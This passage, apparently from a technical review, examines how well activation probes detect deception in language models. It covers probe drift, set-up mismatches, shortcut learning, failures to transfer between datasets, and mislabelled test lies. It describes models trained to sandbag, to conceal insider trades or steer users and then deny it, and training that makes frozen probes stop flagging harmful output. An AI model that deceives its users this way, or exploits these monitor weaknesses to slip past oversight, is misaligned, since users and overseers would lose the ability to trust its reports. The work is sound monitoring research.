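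Realignment requires the old model's weights or saved activations, and it doesn't reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 cases each. Ridge regression fits a flexible map like A, with a penalty on large entries, while Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. After realignment, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

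### Probes that carry over to other models

Instead of repairing a probe after each change, a researcher can give it inputs that depend less on the model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos use relative representations, a method from Moschella and colleagues. They choose k fixed texts, called anchors, and describe every new text by how similar its activation is to the activation of each anchor. They measure similarity by the angle between two vectors,

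s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) ),

so the probe's input for a text x is

R(x) = [ s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(a_k)) ],

where a₁ to a_k are the anchors and g(x) joins the activations from every layer of the model into one long vector. With 300 anchors, R(x) always has 300 entries, however wide or deep the model is. A rotation of the activations leaves all the angles unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the honest and deceptive responses on topic A are 53 degrees apart both before and after the rotation. Two separately trained models are not exact rotations of each other, however, so whether their angles are similar enough for a shared probe is an empirical question.

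On average, the transferred probes worked fairly well. The table shows AUROC for detecting unsafe answers, on two datasets, and for predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct. Before transferring a probe, Bakker and Louizos compared probes from several labelled models and chose the one that worked best on the other labelled models.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
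|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solutions, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Some transferred probes failed completely despite these averages. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original group, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79, so the transferred probe missed information that was present in the activations. On BeaverTails, a probe transferred from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.43, worse than chance. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. A team would therefore need labelled examples from the new model to find out whether a transferred probe works, and it could use the same examples to fit a new one.

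The results for updates to a single model are more encouraging. After the refusal training described above, anchor probes lost at most 0.012 of AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller one. These probes combined six layers, while the ordinary probes each used one. Anchor probes restricted to one layer were often less stable than ordinary probes on the larger model, so combining layers may account for much of the improvement. Bakker and Louizos did not test any probe for deception.

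### Drift during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes dishonesty among its tests. It uses probe scores as a training signal, so that fine-tuning pushes a model's activations towards the side the probe classifies as honest or harmless. The study compares frozen probes, probes updated after every training step, and probes retrained from scratch each time.

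In the harmfulness experiments, the frozen probes soon stopped flagging harmful answers, although the models continued to give them. Scores had fallen for both harmful and harmless answers, so the harmful ones were now below the threshold, but the two groups remained separable. The updated and retrained probes ended up at angles of up to 90 degrees to the originals. The angle alone does not prove that the old direction had stopped working, because different directions can separate the same two classes.

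Probes fitted from scratch after fine-tuning still worked. For dishonesty in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on held-out data of the kind used to train it, compared with 0.99 before fine-tuning. On answers given under pressure to lie, from the MASK benchmark, new probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model. This is the most direct evidence that a new probe can still detect dishonesty after a model changes. It is weak evidence of how quickly a frozen probe loses accuracy in normal use, because here the training worked directly against the probe.

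There is no good direct evidence on whether ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, makes deception probes stale. Tsatsos considered testing probes for harmful requests on models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but left those models out because their activations had barely changed. Their cosine similarity with the base model was at least 0.9998 for each prompt, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Shire and Kim describe another study that followed frozen probes on two models through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of the supervised stage.

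Reinforcement learning can change activations more than this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a large learned list. The overlap between the features active in the original model and those active during training fell steadily from 100% to 72%. The largest change in any feature was almost five times as great at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13. This suggests that a probe at a late layer is more likely to lose accuracy, but the study did not test whether any probe did. Drift probably depends on how long the training lasts and what it rewards, so a team should test its probe after reinforcement learning, as after any other change to the weights.

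### Checking the model and the settings

A probe can also fail because the software runs it on the wrong model or reads the wrong vector. The code will usually still produce a number, so the mistake is easy to miss. Whoever fits a probe should save the following details with it, and whoever runs it should compare them with the current set-up.

| Item | What to save with the probe | A mismatch that is easy to miss |
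|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each weight file | A new version under the same name |
| Adapters | Which LoRA matrices the model uses, and their hashes | An adapter that is active for only some users |
| Precision | The number format and quantization method | A 4-bit copy of a model tested at 16 bits |
| Chat template | The full template, the default system prompt and the tokenizer version | A template that inserts today's date |
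| Layer | The layer number and what counts as layer 0 | Code that counts the token embeddings as a layer |
| Token position | The exact token, or the range to average | Padding at the end of a shorter text |
| Scaling | Every constant subtracted from or divided into the activations | Averages recalculated on new data |
| Sign | Whether a high score means honesty or deception | An honesty vector in a deception monitor |

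Comparing configuration files is not enough to identify a model's weights. Shire and Kim compare seven settings, including the number of layers and vocabulary size, in 18 pairs of models from before and after an update. In 11 pairs, all seven settings were the same although the weights had changed. Comparing hashes of the weight files would have revealed all of these updates.

Numerical precision may matter more for small models. When Bakker and Louizos quantized Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.036 AUROC, mostly at one layer. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the loss was 0.002.

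Which token a probe reads at a given position depends on the chat template. Templates add tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends, so the last token of a formatted prompt is often one of these markers and not the user's last word. Duan reads the last token of a formatted prompt, while Tsatsos uses no template and averages the last eight tokens of the text. The phrase "the end of the prompt" could describe both, but a probe built for one method would receive quite different vectors from the other.

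Errors in scaling are common because many training programs standardise each entry first. They subtract its mean μ_j over the training data and divide by its standard deviation σ_j, so the score is

score = Σ_j w_j (h_j − μ_j)/σ_j + b.

If a monitor applies the weights w to the raw activations, it gives every entry the wrong weight. The simplest precaution is to build the standardisation into the probe by saving the weights w_j/σ_j and the constant b − Σ_j w_j μ_j/σ_j. The monitor can then use raw activations, with no separate μ and σ to lose.

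### Replaying stored inputs

A replay test checks all of these settings at once. After fitting the probe, the team chooses perhaps 100 conversations, runs them through the target model and saves the scores s_i. Before each later run, it scores the same conversations again, giving s_i′, and requires that

max_i |s_i′ − s_i| ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The stored conversations should include complete responses, which the model reads without generating new ones. A newly generated response could contain different words, and its score would then change for reasons unrelated to the set-up.

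The tolerance can't be zero, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on the batch size, which is how many texts the computer processes together. The team can choose it by repeating the test on the unchanged model with different batch sizes and on each type of machine it plans to use. If those scores never differ by more than 0.02, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves some margin. The tolerance should also be small compared with the distance between typical scores and the threshold, or the test could pass while many decisions change.

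The pattern of differences can help to locate a fault, as these invented scores show.

| Stored score | Rounding only | Sign reversed | Mean not subtracted | Wrong layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −3.01 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| −1.0 | −0.99 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −1.7 |
| 4.0 | 4.02 | −4.0 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, only the column with rounding errors passes. When the monitor fails to subtract the mean, every score rises by 2.5 but their order stays the same, so a test based on AUROC would miss the fault. Storing each conversation both as text and as the token numbers the model originally received helps locate faults. If the scores match for the token numbers but not for the text, the fault is in the chat template or the tokenizer.

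A pass means that the monitor computes the same scores as when the team tested the probe, so the earlier test results, good or poor, still apply to the same kind of data.

After a deliberate change to the weights, such as fine-tuning or latent adversarial training, the replay test should fail. The size of the score differences doesn't show how much accuracy the probe has lost, because scores can move a long way without changing order. Shire and Kim tested a related check that is more useful here, which scores stored harmless prompts on the updated model and estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of those scores. In their first group of updates, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases.

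That check covers false alarms but not missed deception. To measure recall, the team needs to compare the old probe with a refitted one on labelled responses from the updated model. After choosing a probe and a threshold, it should save a new set of replay scores, because the old ones came from the previous model.

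## Checking whether the probe has learned deception or a shortcut

A probe can read the right vectors from the right model and still have learned something other than deception. It may have memorised quirks of its training examples, in which case it fails on new data of the same kind. Or it may have learned a shortcut, a real feature such as length or the wording of an instruction that accompanied deception in the training data. This probe passes tests on new data of the same kind but fails when the feature no longer accompanies deception.

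### Perfect accuracy on random labels

If three points in a plane don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into two classes however they are labeled. This isn't always possible with four points. For example, if one pair of opposite corners of a square has one label and the other pair has another, no straight line can separate the two classes.

A similar rule holds in higher dimensions. Take n activations with d entries each, give them any labels y_i = ±1, and look for weights that reproduce the labels exactly:

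w·h_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, n.

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant b. They always have a solution if n is at most d + 1 and none of the points lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. So a linear probe in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 such points, however they are labelled.

Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe has 8,193 unknowns: one weight per entry, plus a bias. With only 500 training examples, the probe could reach perfect training accuracy even if the labels were random. Even with 16,386 examples, twice the number of unknowns, a theorem by Thomas Cover shows that a linear probe could still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

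The penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to fit individual examples, and so does giving it fewer inputs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and fitted some probes to only the first 20 principal components of the activations. These probes had 21 adjustable numbers and about 1,200 training examples, and still reached an AUROC of 0.984 to 0.998 on held-out data. They can't have reached those scores by memorising examples, but they could have done so by learning a shortcut.

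### Splits and shuffled labels

A held-out test detects memorisation only if the test examples are not near-copies of training examples. Zou and colleagues record an activation at every token of a statement. If a researcher splits these activations at random, token 5 of a statement may go into the training set and token 6 into the test set, with the same label and nearly the same content. A probe that has memorised the statement will then classify token 6 correctly, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

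Contrast pairs can cause the opposite error. The two halves of a pair contain the same sentence but have opposite labels. If the honest half is in the training set and the deceptive half is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the sentence as honest tends to score the deceptive half too low. Researchers avoid both errors by keeping the two halves, with all their tokens and any paraphrases, on the same side of the split.

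A control with shuffled labels checks the whole procedure. The researcher assigns the labels at random, repeats every step, including the choice of layer and penalty, and tests the resulting probe on held-out data. With contrast pairs, the researcher swaps the two labels within each pair with probability one half. If there were no signal, the real probe would beat all of 99 shuffled versions only one time in a hundred. In the earlier example of 40 layers and five labelled pairs, the shuffled versions would also have produced perfect validation scores, which would have exposed the lucky choice of layer.

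*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clean result. On an artificial task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the real probes scored at least 99.97%, and average control accuracy over ten shuffles stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. The control moved each sequence's labels together, so the shuffled data kept the structure of the real data.

Random labels can also measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. Because the same words recur in the test data, a probe can score well on the control by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

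| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, but it could also memorise far more. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. Weight decay helped, but only at well-chosen settings.

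Shuffling all the labels removes every link between labels and activations, including shortcuts. To measure how much a known shortcut contributes, a researcher can instead shuffle labels within groups that share the shortcut feature, such as topic. Suppose half of a dataset's conversations are about fraud and half are about cooking, and 80% of the fraud conversations are deceptive but only 20% of the cooking conversations are. A probe that uses only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling labels within each topic preserves these percentages, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels will also score about 0.80. A probe trained on the real labels that scores 0.85 is therefore only 0.05 better than the topic shortcut.

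*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict success or failure, where the success rate depends on an activation's position. All 50 of its main probes beat the controls shuffled within position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. However, the method requires a list of suspected shortcuts. A deception probe can also be highly selective even if it relies only on the length of a response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property of interest, which is too strong a conclusion for deception probes.

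### Shortcuts that pass those checks

The most obvious shortcut is to detect the instruction to be honest or deceptive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* contains direct evidence that probes can do this. In 29–41% of its "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.998 on the confirmed lies and 0.999 on the other "deceptive" examples. For the largest model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes were therefore detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention it produced, and their scores did not depend on whether the answer was false.

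A detector can also confuse lying with other kinds of text. In 2024, an independent researcher rebuilt the detector of Zou and colleagues on Mistral-7B, an open model, and tried it on everyday requests. It separated requested lies from requested facts well. But it also responded strongly to short stories, and to correct answers about code and simple reasoning:

- A program that prints "hello world" caused much less reaction than one that prints "do as i say".
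- The reading for a simple subtraction problem changed when an invented currency replaced dollars.
- When the researcher wrote the model's answer to "Do you like dogs?", the detector responded to "No" but not to "Yes".

These errors suggest that the detector responded when the model did anything other than recall familiar facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* summarises this as high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that the detector caught lies but also flagged much that was not a lie. Adding stories labelled as honest to the training data stopped the false alarms on stories with logistic regression, but not with PCA or the difference of means. It did nothing for the false alarms on code and reasoning. On another small model, Phi-3, the detector hardly responded to stories or hallucinations, so the false alarms found on one model don't reliably predict those on another.

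Role-play prompts can also give a probe a shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the simplest version of the test, all the false answers follow a character prompt and all the true ones follow a neutral prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In a stricter version, the true and the false answer both follow the same character prompt, and many of the eight probes tested failed.

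They then built three datasets to find out what the probes had learned. Each reverses the usual relationship between truth and one possible shortcut.

| Possible shortcut | Usual relationship | How the test reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The model finds true answers more probable | Earlier examples reward false answers, so a false answer becomes more probable |
| The character's belief | The character believes what is true | The character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but need not say so |
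| Compliance | Honest answers follow the model's instructions | The false answer uses the required square brackets and the true one does not |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests, but a new linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with an instruction, which breaks the link between truth and compliance. The same team designed the probe and the tests, so the probe still needs testing on shortcuts the team did not have in mind.

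Compliance may also explain a false alarm in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. A probe that scores departures from the assigned role as deceptive would make this mistake. The mistake would be serious because the monitor would penalise honesty under pressure.

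The likelihood test is also relevant when the honest and deceptive examples have different writers. Suppose the model wrote the honest answers in a dataset, and researchers wrote the deceptive ones and inserted them as its responses. The model will usually assign a higher probability to its own words, so a probe can separate the classes by how probable the text is. Using the model's own responses for both classes, or inserted text for both, avoids this problem.

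Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, and a probe could detect that uncertainty instead of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested for this shortcut by estimating uncertainty at the probe's layer and removing its contribution. AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across four models and three datasets, which is evidence that the probes did not rely much on uncertainty.

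### From one dataset to another

Testing a probe on a dataset from a different source can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In August 2026, an independent researcher did this with three sets of responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released, from role-playing scenarios, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The researcher trained logistic-regression probes on each set for five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and tested every probe on the other two.

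On held-out examples from the same set, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different set, the average was 0.468, and 11 results were below 0.5. Probes trained on role-play had strikingly low scores on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC, role-play to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
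| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

An AUROC of 0.157 means that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one only 15.7% of the time, so a monitor with a threshold would tend to flag honest responses more often than deceptive ones. A probe that had found nothing would have an AUROC of about 0.5. These scores carry information about deception, but in reverse, and changing their sign would give an AUROC of 0.843. However, developers would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the sign was wrong, and changing it would also reverse the probe's scores on role-play, where the original sign is correct.

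A shortcut that reverses between datasets is enough to cause this. In the invented example below, the first entry of an activation tracks deception in both datasets. The second tracks response length, and deceptive responses are longer than honest ones in dataset A but shorter in dataset B. The difference of means gives the weights (1, 3) on dataset A and (1, 0) on the two datasets combined.

| Response | Activation | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
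|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| A, deceptive | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| B, honest | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |
| B, deceptive | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |

The probe trained on dataset A has an AUROC of 1 on A and 0 on dataset B, although a direction exists that works on both. A failure to transfer therefore shows that the training data was not enough to identify a shared direction, but one may still exist.

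The cause of the reversal is unknown. The role-play responses are free conversation and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the two sets differ in many superficial ways that a probe could pick up. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even on the smallest model, which also suggests that this set contains an easy shortcut. The reversal doesn't fully explain the poor overall average, because the other 25 transfer tests averaged only 0.52.

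These numbers may not hold for larger models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses and the small models only read them, so the small models' activations may contain little about why Llama wrote what it did. Cooney and colleagues also found that probes tend to work better on more capable models. On Llama-3.3-70B itself, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the August researcher reproduced their published figures from the scores they released.

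The result may also depend heavily on the set-up. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play responses from the same source and tested it on sandbagging, also with Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They used layer 15 of 32, while the August test used a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model, and the two tests used different numbers of honest and deceptive examples. Neither probe detected sandbagging reliably, but the gap between the results shows that a single transfer figure is weak evidence of how well a probe generalizes.

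A larger model alone may not solve the problem either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* included Llama-3.3-70B among its models, and in the Gemma 3 tests the largest model had the worst average transfer.

### One direction or many

A probe trained on one kind of deception should work on the others if every kind moves a model's activations along the same direction and the probe has found that direction. Before collecting its data, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* set a standard for this: an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every dataset the probe was not trained on. Its datasets covered lies told on instruction, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

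| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
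| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

No transfer result reaches 0.90, while every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset. This is strong evidence against expecting a probe trained on one narrow dataset to work everywhere. The study attributes the failures to the geometry of the activations rather than the choice of layer. The support for this is weak because the analysis starts from average transfer scores of 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model, while the table gives 0.575 and 0.418.

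One direction was enough for the dataset of instructed lies. A logistic regression on 50 principal components, or on all the entries, computes one weighted sum, so it uses a single direction, and its AUROC was nearly 1. The study also rejects the idea of a single direction because a probe limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, and adding components raised the score. That result doesn't rule out a single direction, because the first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, which may have little to do with deception.

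Layer choice also complicates the study's remedy for changes in writing style, which was to train the probe on more varied styles. On the 27B model, the original probe averaged 0.485 on four unfamiliar styles, and the probe trained on more varied styles averaged 0.983 at a different layer. At that second layer, a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.921. The varied data therefore added 0.062, and most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer.

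Boxo and colleagues provide the main evidence that deception has many directions. They found 20 to nearly 100 by repeatedly removing a probe's direction and training a new probe. This count can exceed the number of ways a model represents deception. In the earlier example with response length, deception moved activations only along (1, 0), but logistic regression learned (1, −1) to cancel out length. Removing that direction leaves (1, 1), which still has an AUROC of 0.75 on the training data. The procedure would therefore find two usable directions although deception had only one effect. Some of the directions Boxo and colleagues found may also be shortcuts, such as wording that their models used more often when arguing for a wrong answer.

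*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that different kinds of deception need different probes. The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, trained a probe on each, and tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The probe trained on the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

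The last figure is probably too high, because it comes from choosing the best probe on the test data. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. On artificial datasets for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Scores from many of the specialised probes were also closely correlated, which suggests that the 16 names correspond to fewer directions.

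Matching a probe to its target achieves only part of the possible improvement in performance. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of their advantage may come from shortcuts specific to each dataset, so these scores are an upper limit rather than a realistic goal.

Yoo and Skapars suggest another explanation, which is that role-play data contain the directions needed to detect other kinds of deception but an ordinary probe gives them too little weight. They kept the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and searched for a small subset on which a probe would transfer well. At each step they added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-play data.

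| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For these two targets, the search selected an average of 14 or 15 components, mostly different from the ones the ordinary probe relied on. For sandbagging, the resulting probe came close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging data. But the search used target labels, so this result shows what is possible rather than what a team could achieve on a kind of deception it has never seen.

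The language model, GPT-5-mini, chose components without using target data. It read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed, and rated how useful that difference would be elsewhere. It rated a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving details as highly useful, and one between discussing medical leave and discussing project status as much less so. Keeping the 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. This evidence is promising but limited, since it comes from one model and one training set.

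These explanations are partly compatible. Activations can contain a shared signal, several specialised ones and many shortcuts, and training on a narrow dataset does little to favour the shared signal. A direct test is to train the probe on several kinds of deception and evaluate it on a kind left out of training. Broad collections such as FIBS make this possible.

### Whether the activations add anything

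A probe may detect real deception and still be redundant if a monitor that reads only the text catches the same cases. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared text monitors alone with the same monitors combined with a probe, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes the advantage they found from adding the probe as modest.

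Comparing the text monitor alone with the monitor and probe together is more informative than comparing their separate scores. Suppose each catches 70 of 100 lies. If they catch the same 70, the probe adds nothing. If only 50 are the same, together they catch 90. Their false alarms also add up, so a fair comparison adjusts the thresholds to give the combination the same false-positive rate as the text monitor alone.

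A probe and the text-based monitor it is compared with also need the same context. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compared its probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.48 to 0.56, while the probes' was close to 1. The classifier's input evidently left out the instructions to lie or be honest, since these would have given the answer away, but the instructions did affect the activations. The result is good evidence that the probes weren't just detecting vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they detected more than a reader could from the whole conversation. A word-frequency classifier is also a weak baseline. GPT-4o, a much stronger one, did about as well as the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

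A text monitor can also help build a harder test. The researcher selects honest and deceptive responses that the monitor scores almost equally and calculates the probe's AUROC on those alone. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, the probe was probably using the same information as the monitor. If it stays high, the activations contain information that the monitor missed, which may reflect deception or a shortcut.

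### A test set with honest look-alikes

A test set for shortcuts should pair each kind of deception with honest responses that resemble it in everything except deception.

| Deception to hold out | Honest look-alike | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A lie told on instruction | A true answer despite the same instruction | Wording of the prompt |
| A false answer in character | A true answer after the same character prompt | Role-play |
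| Hiding an insider trade | Admitting the trade in the same scenario | Topic |
| A false denial | A true denial of similar length | Negation and length |
| A lie to protect an employer | A true answer that harms the employer | Compliance with the role |
| A deliberately wrong test answer | A sincere attempt at the same question, right or wrong | Format and difficulty |
| An agent concealing a side task | An agent openly reporting the same task | Suspicious actions |

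The set should also contain ordinary work that has caused false alarms, including fiction, unusual code, reasoning with invented words, and open discussion of lying. The target model should write the responses in both classes.

If there are seven kinds of deception, the team trains the probe seven times, leaving out one kind and its look-alikes each time. The team reports all seven results because an average can hide a kind for which the probe's scores are reversed. Each result needs enough examples to be informative. In the August test, one split left only about 17 honest role-play dialogues for validation, and AUROC varied from 0.88 to 0.97 across random splits. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02 by a common approximation.

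If the probe fails on a look-alike, the team can add examples of it to the training data, but the test then needs a new look-alike to replace it. Fixing one kind of false alarm may leave others in place. Training fixed the Mistral detector's false alarms on stories, but those on code and reasoning remained.

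## Checking whether the test lies are really lies

A test set with honest look-alikes still needs correct labels, and a transcript alone often isn't enough to tell whether the model believed what it said. A false statement may be a misconception the model picked up in training, and a model that denies having a hidden goal may have learned to say so without knowing of any such goal.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two probes. If 20 of 100 examples labeled as lies are sincere mistakes, a probe that flags every real lie and nothing else would have a measured recall of 80%. A probe that flags every false statement, sincere or not, would have a measured recall of 100% on the same examples.

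### Three kinds of evidence for a belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something, and each can mislead. They count everything before the response as context, including the model's written reasoning.

The simplest check is to look for evidence in the context that contradicts the model's statement. Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests, the tool reports three failures, and the agent tells the user that everything passed. Anyone with the transcript can label this, and the label holds for any competent model, so this method suits a large training set such as FIBS. But the agent may have overlooked the report in a long transcript, or may not have believed it. Cooney and colleagues expect models to absorb plausible facts from a system prompt, but are less sure that a model fully adopts an implausible one.

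Another check is whether the model gives a stable answer when it is under no pressure to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions without pressure and kept a question only if the model chose the same letter all ten times. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another letter. If the model switched, they counted the response as deceptive. They sampled up to 16 responses per question to get both honest and deceptive ones, and applied the probes to the follow-up question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

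At a threshold carried over from FIBS, the axial probe (the small transformer) flagged 53–97% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 0–7% on all but the two models with the fewest active parameters, where it raised many false alarms. But a model that switches its answer to match the key may not be lying, since it may have concluded that the key is right. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem, because "Yes" is false even for a model that trusts the key. For that "Yes" to be a lie, though, the model must know what it would have said without the key. The ten neutral answers establish what it would have said, but not that it knows this.

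Finally, researchers can rely on what they know about the model's training. Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to steer users who asked about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. The model was trained to steer users only when a line in the system prompt marked them as enterprise customers. On held-out questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and never to users on the free tier. The same denial is therefore a lie when given to an enterprise user and arguably true when given to a free-tier user. The axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and only 2% of the free-tier ones.

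A model can learn to behave deceptively without believing that it is doing so, and its training is then misleading evidence that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues quote the developers of one set of sandbagging models, who thought their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Such a model gives the wrong answers it was trained to give, but it may be sincere when it denies sandbagging.

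Herrmann and Levinstein (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, argue that no prompt can reveal what a model "really thinks" independent of context. A neutral question is also a context, and the model gives the answer that fits it. Ten identical answers to a neutral question show that the answer is stable, but they don't prove that the model held the same view under pressure.

They also argue that a probe may learn "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", because researchers can train it only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes for truth on LLaMA-30B with negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance, and adding other negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little. They tried only late layers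 of one early model, so the result is weak evidence about current probes, but the argument about training labels doesn't depend on it. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

### Label faults in earlier tests

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The evidence was best for models with a secret belief about the user's gender. Their makers had tested whether the belief affected answers to other questions.

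They also found faults in a Liars' Bench test that uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Liars' Bench is a 2025 collection of test lies. If a model answers correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the prompt makes the harm plain, the test counts the wrong answer as a lie. A language model without refusal training checked the source questions and marked 20% as having the wrong official answer, 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having no correct one. Manual spot checks found a similar error rate.

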